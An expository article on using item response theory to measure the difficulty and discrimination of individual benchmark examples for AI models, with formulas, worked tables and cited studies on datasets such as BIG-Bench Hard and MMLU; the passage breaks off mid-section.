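# Difficulty and discrimination of individual examples as signs of heterogeneity within a benchmark dataset

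## What an average score hides, and how single examples are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of examples used to compare AI models. Each example is a question or other input with a rule for scoring the answer; psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, calls it an item. Researchers usually report one number per model, its accuracy, which is the share of examples it gets right. Examples in the same dataset may differ in how hard they are, how well they separate strong models from weak ones, and which ability they test. Statisticians estimate the first two for each example as its difficulty and discrimination. Both measures come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the example's properties.

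Two models with the same accuracy can fail on quite different examples. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 examples from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 examples right (56.5%) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239 right (56.2%), but on 2,158 examples exactly one of the two was right.

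That count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models that were each right 56% of the time, and whose answers were independent, would disagree on nearly half the examples. These two disagree on 37%. The breakdown by task is better evidence. On the 250 adjective-order examples, the Phi model scored 92.0% and the DeepSeek model 56.0%, and that 36-point gap is too large to be due to chance. On geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 21.6% and the DeepSeek model 55.6%.

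A starker case comes from Web of Lies, a BBH task with 250 yes-or-no puzzles. A model called BgGPT got all 122 examples right whose correct answer is "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer is "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their accuracies, 48.8% and 51.2%, suggest two equally mediocre models, yet there is no example that both got right. Presumably each model favours one answer, though the records show only whether each response was right or wrong.

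### The response matrix

Such comparisons need a table, called the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per example. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The models in the rows are the model pool. The BBH matrix has about 7.8 million cells. The average of a row is that model's accuracy, and the share of zeros in a column is that example's error rate.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, suggest sorting the rows by accuracy and the columns by error rate. If one ability and one difficulty scale explain most of the answers, a diagonal pattern appears, in which strong models get nearly every example right and weak models get only the easy ones right. Answers don't have to follow this pattern, and those of the two Web of Lies models clearly don't.

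A slice is a subset of a dataset that someone picks out for separate scoring. Examples can be chosen by label (all Web of Lies examples, or only those with the answer "Yes"), by an algorithm's grouping, by error rate, or by loss, a numerical penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer. Slicing by error rate takes little computation and needs no statistical model, so IRT must provide additional information to justify its complexity. An error rate records how many models failed an example but not which ones. If the weaker half of the models fails one example and a random half fails another, the two examples have the same error rate.

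### Three formulas and one curve

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right, and 0 otherwise. The simplest IRT formula is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

$P$ is the probability of a right answer, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... The ability of model $i$, written $\theta_i$, is its estimated position on the scale that IRT infers from the answers. The difficulty of example $j$, written $b_j$, is on the same scale. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and it is one half when they are equal.

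The two-parameter model (2PL) multiplies that gap by the discrimination $a_j$ of the example:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

With a large $a_j$, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor $c_j$, the chance that even a very weak model has:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=c_j+\frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

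For a multiple-choice question with four options, $c_j$ would be about 0.25 under blind guessing. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, motivates this floor by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and guesses correctly with probability $c_j$. He adds that the formula can fit the data whether or not this is true. The floor changes the meaning of difficulty, because at $\theta_i=b_j$ the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 1, which is 62.5% for a floor of 0.25. $b_j$ is the ability that gives an even chance only in the 1PL and 2PL.

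| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2PL, discrimination 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 2PL, discrimination 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 3PL, discrimination 1, floor 0.25 | 34% | 45% | 62.5% | 80% | 91% |

A model's chance of success on one example rises with its ability along an S-shaped success curve, which psychometricians call the item characteristic curve. Difficulty shifts the curve left or right, discrimination sets its steepness in the middle, and the guessing floor raises its left end. In the 1PL, all curves have the same shape and never cross, so the harder of two examples is harder for every model. In the 2PL, curves can cross, so which example is harder can depend on the model's ability. In the table, the example with discrimination 2 is easier than the other for a model one unit above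 their shared difficulty and harder for a model one unit below it.

Plain accuracy is enough under the 1PL. Truong and Koyejo prove that the total number of right answers then contains all the information the answers provide about a model's ability, so knowing which examples it got right adds nothing. Under the 2PL, the total that contains this information is a weighted one, $\sum_j a_jY_{ij}$, in which each right answer counts in proportion to the example's discrimination. Birnbaum illustrates this with a test of four examples with discriminations 100, 100, 1 and 1. The first two determine nearly the whole ranking, and the other two break ties.

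Neither formula can reproduce the BBH case, in which one model leads the other by 36 points on adjective order but trails it by 34 on geometric shapes. Luo and colleagues point out that under the 1PL, and under the 2PL with positive discriminations, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each example correctly. Whatever abilities a fit assigns to the Phi and DeepSeek models, it must therefore predict that one of them leads on every task or that they tie on every task.

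### Estimating abilities and examples together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand. Both have to come out of the response matrix, which sounds circular and in a sense is. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe the standard way round the problem, a procedure that goes back to Birnbaum:

1. Give each model a provisional ability, for instance its number of right answers.
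2. Treat those abilities as known. For each example, find the difficulty and discrimination (and the guessing floor, if there is one) that make its column of rights and wrongs most probable.
3. Treat the example values as known, and re-estimate each model's ability from its row in the same way.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the fit is good enough or after a set number of rounds.

In the 1PL, step 3 raises a model's ability estimate if the model has more right answers than the formula predicts and lowers it if the model has fewer. Each model adds one unknown and, in the 2PL, each example adds two, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out. For the BBH matrix, that would make 12,870 unknowns.

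The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero, commonly the average ability. An ability of 0 then means "average for this pool", and a difficulty of 1 is also meaningful only relative to that pool.

Many analysts prefer a variant of the procedure, marginal maximum likelihood, which assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, averages over that curve while estimating the examples, and only then places each model on the scale. They prefer it because estimating everything jointly biases the example values when the test is short, however many test-takers there are. Truong and Koyejo consider this bias small in practice above about 100 examples. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses marginal maximum likelihood for eight safety benchmarks, counting a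 safe response as a right answer. Benchmarks often have a small number of models with similar abilities and a great many examples, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard methods were not designed for this setting.

All of this rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a single number, the model's ability, captures everything about the model that affects its chance of success. The second, local independence, is that a model's answers are independent of each other once its ability is fixed. As Birnbaum explains it, a test-taker of given ability is equally likely to get the second question right whether or not their first answer was right. Local independence lets an analyst multiply the probabilities of single answers to get the probability of a whole row.

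Local independence can fail even for a language model that keeps no memory from one question to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* explains that two examples may share some factor besides ability, so that success on one helps predict success on the other. In Web of Lies, for example, anyone who knows that BgGPT got one "Yes" puzzle right can predict its result on the next "Yes" puzzle far better than its middling accuracy would suggest. Local independence and the assumption of a single ability tend to fail together, because a second ability could usually represent the shared factor.

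"Chance of success" is also hard to interpret for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, as language models often do when sampling randomness is off. Birnbaum's definition still works, because his curve gives the probability that a randomly chosen test-taker of a given ability will succeed. The curve can therefore describe variation among equally able models even if none of them behaves randomly.

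### From school tests to language models

IRT grew out of educational testing. Frederic Lord developed much of the theory at the Educational Testing Service in the United States in the early 1950s, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published what is now called the Rasch model in 1960. Lord based his curves on the normal distribution. Birnbaum replaced them with logistic curves, which are easier to work with and, after rescaling, differ from Lord's by less than 0.01 at every point. Large testing programmes widely adopted IRT from the 1980s, when computers could do the estimation.

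Machine-learning researchers adopted item response theory in the 2010s. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo cite applications to classifiers from 2015 onwards, and used it to analyse AI agents on Atari games and in a general video-game competition. In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace a parallel line of work from Lalor and colleagues in 2016 to language models. In 2024, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated language models' full scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 100 selected examples.

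Most recent applications have likewise aimed to make tests cheaper. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) cut six benchmarks with 28,632 examples to less than 3% of that size, and Hofmann and colleagues (2025) choose each next question based on the model's answers so far. Other researchers aim for better statistics. In a report from NIST, the US standards agency, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) warn that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on implicit assumptions, and they fit explicit statistical models that also estimate each example's difficulty. A third group, which includes Luo and colleagues, does more diagnostic work and studies what a dataset is made of.

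### Three meanings of heterogeneity

"Heterogeneous" can mean three different things when someone says it of a dataset, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Heterogeneity can mean a spread of difficulty. Almost every test has one, and the 1PL model fully accommodates it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a standard deviation of difficulty of only 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on a benchmark whose response matrix shows a smooth gradient from easy to hard. A wide spread is not a defect, and if it is the only irregularity, accuracy still ranks the models correctly.

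Heterogeneity can mean that examples differ in discrimination. Birnbaum already had evidence of this from five tests taken by 3,805 people, in which correlations between single questions and the test score varied at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, discrimination varies about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests reject equal discrimination on all eight. Plain accuracy then wastes information, because it gives an example that barely separates the models the same weight as one that separates them sharply. The chance of a correct answer still rises with the same ability on every example, though.

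Heterogeneity can also mean a mixture of abilities, where some examples require one skill and others another, so that no single $\theta_i$ describes a model. Only this kind of heterogeneity means that the dataset measures more than one thing. Truong and Koyejo think benchmarks are rarely free of it. If models that do well on one group of examples do no better than other models on a second group, or do worse, the overall mean is a poor guide to performance on either group.

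Followers of Rasch hold, as Truong and Koyejo report, that examples with unequal discrimination do not measure the same thing and that those that misfit should be discarded. The other school answers that real tests have unequal slopes and that a model should describe them. The second school seems right logically, since curves with different slopes are compatible with one ability. But the Rasch side has a practical point, since a fit with one ability does not show whether an example has low discrimination because it is noisy or because it measures something the main scale leaves out.

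*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, among MMLU subjects, college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics have the lowest average discriminations, while high school government and politics has one of the highest. The mathematics questions may be poor measures for the models tested, or they may track a mathematical skill that the common scale mostly misses. The difficulty estimates help little in choosing between these explanations, because the analysis computes them by dividing by discrimination, which makes them unstable as discrimination approaches zero.

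A second "ability" does not have to be a skill. Luo and colleagues mapped the BBH examples according to which models got them right, and among a task's yes-or-no examples, near neighbours almost always had the same correct answer. Across four benchmarks, with the prompt held the same, examples grouped more strongly by correct answer when the evaluator scored the option letters rather than the option text.

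## Difficulty, and when it says more than an error rate

An error rate only counts failures. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that a measure of difficulty should also depend on how capable the models that solve or fail an example are. They therefore use the 1PL, an IRT model, to estimate difficulties in 25 benchmarks. But when every model has answered every example, the 1PL's difficulties depend only on how many models solved each example, so they rank the examples in the same order as error rates do.

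### Why 1PL difficulty follows the error rate

The proof is short. Under local independence, the probability of the whole response matrix is the product of the probabilities of its cells. The logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, is

$$\log L=\sum_i\sum_j\left[Y_{ij}(\theta_i-b_j)-\log(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j})\right]$$

Write $r_i$ for the number of examples that model $i$ got right, and $s_j$ for the number of models that got example $j$ right. Multiplying out the first term gives

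$$\log L=\sum_i\theta_i r_i-\sum_j b_j s_j-\sum_i\sum_j\log(1+e^{\theta_i-b_j})$$

The single answers have dropped out, and only the row and column totals remain. At the best-fitting difficulty, the derivative with respect to $b_j$ is zero, which means that

$$s_j=\sum_i\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of models that solve an example of difficulty $b_j$. It is the same function of $b_j$ for every example, because the same models answered them all, and it falls as $b_j$ rises. Each total therefore corresponds to exactly one difficulty, and a lower total means a higher difficulty. If the seven strongest of twelve models solve one example and the seven weakest solve another, the two examples get the same difficulty.

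Other ways of fitting the 1PL don't change this. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over a bell curve of abilities, but the term $-\sum_j b_j s_j$ remains after averaging, and the rest of the likelihood treats all examples alike. The same is true of a Bayesian fit with the same prior for each example, which Sun and colleagues use. They also let models try each example several times, in which case $s_j$ is the total number of successes.

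Some researchers skip the fitting. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) computes difficulty as $\log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$, where $p_j$ is the average score on the example. This equals the 1PL estimate only if all models have the same ability. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, an example of difficulty 1 has an error rate of about 70%, and the formula gives 0.83 instead of 1. The formula still puts the examples in the right order.

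So a slice such as "the hardest tenth" contains the same examples whichever measure an analyst uses, and only the spacing between examples differs. On the shortcut scale, an increase in error rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the difficulty, while an increase from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Equal-width bins of difficulty will therefore group the examples differently from equal-width bins of error rate, although moving the cut-offs would turn one set of groups into the other.

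The 1PL cannot assign a finite difficulty to an example that every model solved or every model failed. Such examples can make up a large part of a dataset. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve solved 143 of the questions, and none solved another 5. Between one and eleven models solved each of the other 258, so the 1PL can give those questions only eleven different difficulties. A Bayesian prior would make the extreme estimates finite, but the 143 questions would still all have the same estimate.

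A more flexible formula can give worse difficulty estimates at the ends of the scale. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tried a four-parameter version, which adds a ceiling on the success of even the strongest models. It placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. Presumably a ceiling close to zero was enough to explain the failures, leaving nothing to determine the difficulty. The study returned to the 1PL.

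A guessing floor breaks the equivalence, if only mildly. With a floor of $c$ on every example, the condition for the best-fitting difficulty becomes

$$\sum_i w_{ij}(Y_{ij}-P_{ij})=0,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{P_{ij}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the predicted chance of success, floor included. With a floor of 0.25, a model two units above the example's difficulty has a weight of 0.97 and a model two units below it has a weight of 0.35. A right answer from the weaker model counts for less because it may well be a guess. Sun and colleagues add such a floor on multiple-choice benchmarks, so there it does matter somewhat who solved an example. On free-answer benchmarks such as MATH-500 it does not.

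### When models have answered different examples

The proof also relied on the same models answering every example. Suppose instead that ten models of ability 2 try example A, ten models of ability −1 try example B, and half of each group succeed. Both error rates are 50%. Under the 1PL, a model has an even chance on an example whose difficulty equals its ability, so the estimated difficulty is 2 for A and −1 for B. A model of ability 0.5 would then have an 18% chance of success on A and an 82% chance on B, despite their equal error rates.

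The calculation assumes the abilities are known. In practice, we have to estimate them from other examples that both groups answered, or at least from a chain of shared examples that links the groups. Without such a link, we can't tell whether the first group is stronger or its example is easier.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated the reverse problem, ranking systems rather than examples. In one simulation, eight security products faced six kinds of attack, with a third of the combinations missing and the hardest attack 3.5 units above the easiest. A mediocre product faced only easy attacks, while the best one faced mostly hard ones. The rank correlation between average scores and true abilities was 0.81, whereas a 2PL fit recovered the true ranking exactly. When twelve simulated language models answered everything, averages and IRT both recovered the true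 ranking. Kang generated the answers from the 2PL formula, so the simulations show how well IRT corrects for missing answers when its assumptions hold, and it may do less well on real answers. Kang also made the missing answers depend on difficulty. Gaps unrelated to ability and difficulty would make averages noisier but wouldn't bias them.

In real response matrices, missing responses can be more common on harder examples. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, models with large thinking budgets sometimes returned cut-off or empty responses on the harder prompts. The scoring treats these as missing, whereas a plain average would count them as wrong. GPT 5.4 at its highest thinking setting lost 2.3% of its responses this way, enough to put its plain average below that of the next setting down, although its IRT ability was higher. Treating the responses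 as missing is fair if the failures have purely infrastructural causes, as *GIM* maintains. But if a model runs out of budget because it cannot find the answer, the empty response is evidence of difficulty, and discarding it makes the prompt look easier than it is.

Adaptive tests, like those of Hofmann and colleagues, by design give each model only some of the examples. Under the 1PL, the most informative next example is one that the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Error rates then drift towards 50% on hard and easy examples alike, and become nearly useless as a measure of difficulty.

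### When examples differ in discrimination

The equivalence also requires equal slopes. A defining property of Rasch's model, the 1PL, is that an evaluated model's total score contains all the information in its answers about its ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the converse theorem, that the answers must follow the 1PL if the total score contains all that information. Treating accuracy as a complete summary of a model therefore assumes that all examples have equal discrimination.

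Take a large pool with standard normal abilities and three examples that follow the 2PL:

| Example | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 2 | Error rate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 78% |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| E | 0.24 | 2 | 38% | 97% | 57% |

C and D have the same difficulty, but their error rates are 21 points apart. About 84% of the models in the pool have an ability below 1. These models mostly fail C, but on D, whose curve is nearly flat, they succeed almost half the time. D and E have the same error rate but quite different difficulties, so D would be grouped with E when slicing by error rate and with C when slicing by difficulty.

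Both groupings are valid. C and D have the same difficulty because a model needs the same ability to have an even chance of answering either correctly. But C is far harder than D for an average model, so the error rate is more useful for finding where the current pool of models fails. D's difficulty is also sensitive to small changes in its error rate. If that rate were 60% instead of 57%, D's difficulty would be about 1.4, whereas the same three-point increase would change E's difficulty by only 0.1.

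*RIDE* (2025) reports a real pair of mathematics questions with the same accuracy, 37.14%, but IRT difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778. Four strong models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash, solved the first question and failed the second. *RIDE* takes this as proof that IRT difficulty is the better measure, since the second question defeats strong models. But since the totals are equal, at least four other models must have done the reverse. A 1PL fit to complete answers would have given both questions the same difficulty, so something else must have separated them. If it was discrimination, the pair resembles D and E, in that most models failed both questions and the second got a higher difficulty because it separates strong from weak models less well, which the word "harder" leaves out.

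An analyst needs enough models to use unequal slopes. Sun and colleagues compared the 1PL with the 2PL using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises every extra parameter. It favoured the 1PL on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and on the other four the 2PL estimates were numerically unreliable. This is weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because most of these benchmarks had only twelve models from which to estimate one extra parameter per example. The study of eight safety benchmarks rejected equal discrimination on all of them. With a dozen models, then, an analyst will often end up using the 1PL, which ranks examples exactly as their error rates do.

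### How widely difficulty is spread in real datasets

*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021), an early large comparison, put 29 English language-understanding datasets on one scale by fitting a single 3PL to all of them. Each example had 90 answers, from 18 models at five stages of training each. CosmosQA, MC-TACO, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge consisted mostly of hard examples, while difficulty was more widely spread in most of the other datasets. The 90 answers were all right or all wrong on about 4% of all examples, and roughly 16% of the examples in NewsQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, were failed by every model.

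"Hard" here means hard for a group of models that is weak by today's standards. Twelve of the 18 were small versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and were pretrained on one million to one billion words. Ninety answers from 18 models also provide less information than answers from 90 different models would.

The more recent *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports standard deviations of difficulty of 0.19 for BoolQ and 0.29 for HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 for ARC-Challenge. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions, HellaSwag of texts for which models choose the best continuation, and ARC-Challenge of school science questions. The study used checkpoints (saved training states) of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It fitted the difficulties to the probability that each checkpoint gave to the correct option, rather than to right and wrong answers.

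A narrow spread makes difficulty a poor basis for slicing. If nearly all examples have the same difficulty, the boundary between an "easy" half and a "hard" half will depend heavily on estimation error. Few, if any, examples will be matched to models far above or below that level. On BoolQ and HellaSwag, the IRT fits failed to predict which training data would give the best 1-billion-parameter model. *Item Response Scaling Laws* attributes this to the examples being similar in both difficulty and discrimination. Their discrimination must also have been low, because examples with equal difficulty and high discrimination would measure abilities near that level very precisely.

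Examples can test different things even when the spread of difficulty is narrow. Suppose half the models in a pool behave like BgGPT on Web of Lies, solving only the puzzles whose answer is "Yes", and the other half behave like Hebrew-Gemma, solving only the rest. Every puzzle then has an error rate of 50%, so the spread of difficulty is zero, even though the dataset consists of two groups of examples and no model solves both.

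The spread of difficulties also depends on the models tested and the units used. In the 2021 study, HellaSwag had a dense cluster of examples that were both difficult and discriminating, and it was among the three datasets best able to separate the strongest models of the time. Those models had been trained on the task, and the study scored their answers as right or wrong. The same questions may look much alike for small checkpoints without that training, which barely distinguish the right option from the others. Under the 2PL, an analyst can double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination without changing any prediction, so a standard deviation of 0.19 means little without the spread of abilities for comparison.

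Two datasets can cover equally wide ranges of difficulty but distribute their examples very differently within those ranges. Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, the examples would have to move to be evenly spread. The distance is 0.164 for MATH-500 and 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 agent tasks, and it is at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks. They also prove that if the accuracy gap between two models changes by at most $L$ per unit of rescaled difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on an evenly spread one by at most $L$ times the distance. For $L=0.5$, this bound is about 8 percentage points on MATH-500.

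Some benchmarks also have gaps, or ranges of difficulty with no examples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the widest gap covers 16.5% of the difficulty range. A model could improve within that gap without changing its score. This figure calls for some caution because difficulty is linked to error rates. Twelve models with four attempts each can produce only 49 different totals, so the 164 problems can have at most 49 different difficulties. Some gaps are therefore unavoidable, though 49 evenly spaced values would leave gaps of only about 2%.

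### Intended and observed difficulty

Many datasets come with difficulty labels that their makers assigned before any model was tested on the questions. These labels record intended difficulty, whereas observed difficulty is measured from the models' answers, using error rate, IRT or loss.

In IndiaFinBench, a question's labelled difficulty has little to do with its error rate. The annotator labelled questions by the number of reasoning steps they require. The 160 easy questions require a single extraction, the 182 medium ones involve several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard ones span several regulations or need complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

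| Accuracy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

Chance may explain a good part of the reversal for LLaMA-3.3-70B, which is the most extreme of twelve results and rests on 64 hard questions. The averages are more informative. They are practically identical, although with so few hard questions the true difference could still be several points. Pall suggests that the hard questions often state their cues explicitly, while a medium question may depend on one subtle qualifying clause. Pall did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and if it is right, counting steps misses what makes these questions hard.

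Another label in the same dataset, the type of task, tracks difficulty much better. The models largely agreed on which types were hard. Their average accuracy was 84.0% on interpreting rules, 77.8% on questions about dates and sequence, and 67.2% on numerical reasoning. They scored highest on spotting contradictions, at 91.5%, but always answering "No" would have scored 85.5% on that task.

Observed difficulty also depends on how answers are scored, so a question can have a high error rate because its answer is awkward to write in the expected form. Pall's figures come from strict matching against a reference answer, which may count a right answer in the wrong format as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.1% overall under strict matching, but a second model acting as judge accepted 94.8% of its answers. Pall therefore attributes Gemini's steady decline in score from easy to hard questions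 to the scoring rule.

Labels of intended difficulty can match how hard models find the questions. On *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests the reading of large engineering drawings, every model scored lower on the questions labelled hard than on those labelled medium, by between 3.1 and 12.9 points. But the labels sort questions only roughly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, scored 56.6% on the medium questions and 48.5% on the hard ones, so it failed many medium questions and solved nearly half of the hard ones.

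*MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit for building exam questions on multiple sclerosis and MRI scans, reports results separately by the difficulty label each question got when it was built and by the number of models, out of twelve, that missed it. That number ranks the questions in the same order as a 1PL fit to complete response data would. *MS-Exam-Gen* warns that it depends on the choice of models and may also reflect ambiguous wording, disagreement between sources or sensitivity to the prompt. Fitting a 1PL would remove none of these problems, because the only information it would use about each question is the same count.

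## Discrimination, and why equally hard examples can tell different things

In the 2PL, the success curve of an example with discrimination $a_j$ is steepest where ability equals difficulty, and there it rises by $a_j/4$ per unit of ability. With a discrimination of 2, a model that is a tenth of a unit stronger is about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed near that point.

A simpler measure of discrimination, which psychometricians call the item-rest correlation, needs no IRT fit. It is the correlation between the ones and zeros in an example's column of the response matrix and the number of other examples each model got right. The count excludes the example itself because it would otherwise be correlated with itself. A high value means that models that solve the example mostly do well on the rest. If the value is near zero, strong and weak models solve the example about equally often,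 and if it is negative, stronger models do worse on it.

### Two examples of equal difficulty

Suppose two examples both have difficulty 0, but one has discrimination 2 and the other 0.5. If the models' abilities are balanced around 0, half the models fail each example, so neither error rate nor difficulty distinguishes them.

| Ability | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, discrimination 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
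| Chance of success, discrimination 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Fisher information, discrimination 2 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fisher information, discrimination 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability. In the 2PL, an answer pulls the ability estimate up or down in proportion to $a_j(Y_{ij}-P_{ij})$, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ability. Fisher information is the average square of that pull:

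$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,(1-P_j(\theta))$$

The product $P(1-P)$ peaks at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and approaches zero when either is nearly certain. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so at ability 0 the first example provides 16 times as much information as the second. Under local independence, information adds up over examples, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model of ability 0, a tester needs 16 examples like the first or 256 like the second to reach a standard error of 0.25.

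This advantage depends on how close the example's difficulty is to the model's ability. On HellaSwag, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that higher discrimination added a lot of information when the two were close and little when they were far apart. In the table, the flatter example is more informative above an ability of about 2.2, because a model that strong almost always solves the steep one.

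Item-rest correlation depends on an example's difficulty as well as its slope. On a long test, the rest score closely approximates ability. In a large pool with standard normal abilities, success correlates with ability at 0.61 for the steep example and 0.24 for the flat one. A third example with discrimination 2 and difficulty 3, which only 1.4% of the pool would solve, has a correlation of 0.21. This is about as low as the flat example's correlation, although the third example's slope is four times as steep.

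### Why an example may fail to separate models

The third example has low discrimination because nearly all the models fail or nearly all succeed, which is visible from the error rate. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. On 8% of the questions, every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. Testing weaker models might show whether such questions have a steep curve at lower ability. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and none of the models solved 85 of them. Testing stronger models would help here, but someone should also check the answer key, since a wrong key can also make every model appear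 to fail.

Guessing lowers discrimination even at moderate error rates. If the steep example of difficulty 0 were a true-or-false question with a guessing floor of 0.5, its correlation with ability would drop from 0.61 to 0.35. In *EduArt* (2026), an art-history benchmark, the correlation between success on a question and the total score averaged 0.51 over 831 questions but only 0.25 for true-or-false questions, which were moderately difficult. Guessing shows up as a success rate near chance among the weakest models.

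Wrong answers help to distinguish blind guessing from partial knowledge. A guesser's wrong answers should be scattered, or follow a habit such as preferring option A, while models with partial knowledge tend to favour particular wrong options. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate curve to each answer option, using 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred gave on average 101% more Fisher information than right-or-wrong scoring alone, which indicates that many wrong answers are not blind guesses.

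Ambiguous wording can make the success curve level off below 1, because even the strongest models will split between two defensible answers. Land and Bikel used the four-parameter model, which estimates this ceiling for each question. Questions with correct answer keys had ceilings near 1 at every level of difficulty, while mislabelled ones clustered at low ceilings. GPT-5.4 had sorted the questions into these groups by weighing the judgements of several strong models. But a low ceiling can also mean that a question is too hard for even the best models tested.

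*WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark on wireless networks, uses a screen that takes less work. It flags questions with an item-rest correlation below 0.15 and treats a low success rate combined with varied answers as a sign of ambiguity. Models guessing at a very hard question would also give varied answers, so a person still has to read the flagged questions.

The remaining cause is that the example tests a different ability from most of the dataset. Its correlation with the overall rest score is then low, but its correlation with the score on a smaller group of examples that test the same ability is high. An analyst who suspects such a group can recompute the rest score using only the examples in it. The correlation should rise if the examples share an ability and stay low if the cause is guessing or noise.

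### Comparing examples of similar difficulty

Letting slopes differ improves predictions when there are enough models to estimate them. Fei and colleagues measured log-loss, a penalty for poor probability forecasts, on answers held out of the fitting. It was 0.444 for the 1PL, 0.391 for the 2PL and 0.384 for the 3PL, so most of the gain came from discrimination and little from the guessing floor. Unequal slopes can also change rankings. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven benchmark suites and found that rankings by IRT ability differed more from rankings by accuracy where discrimination varied more.

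*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares discrimination at similar error rates. It covers 567 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The MMLU data include answers from 66 models from before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro data include answers from 72 models from after June 2024. The paper sorts the questions into five bands by the share of models that solved them.

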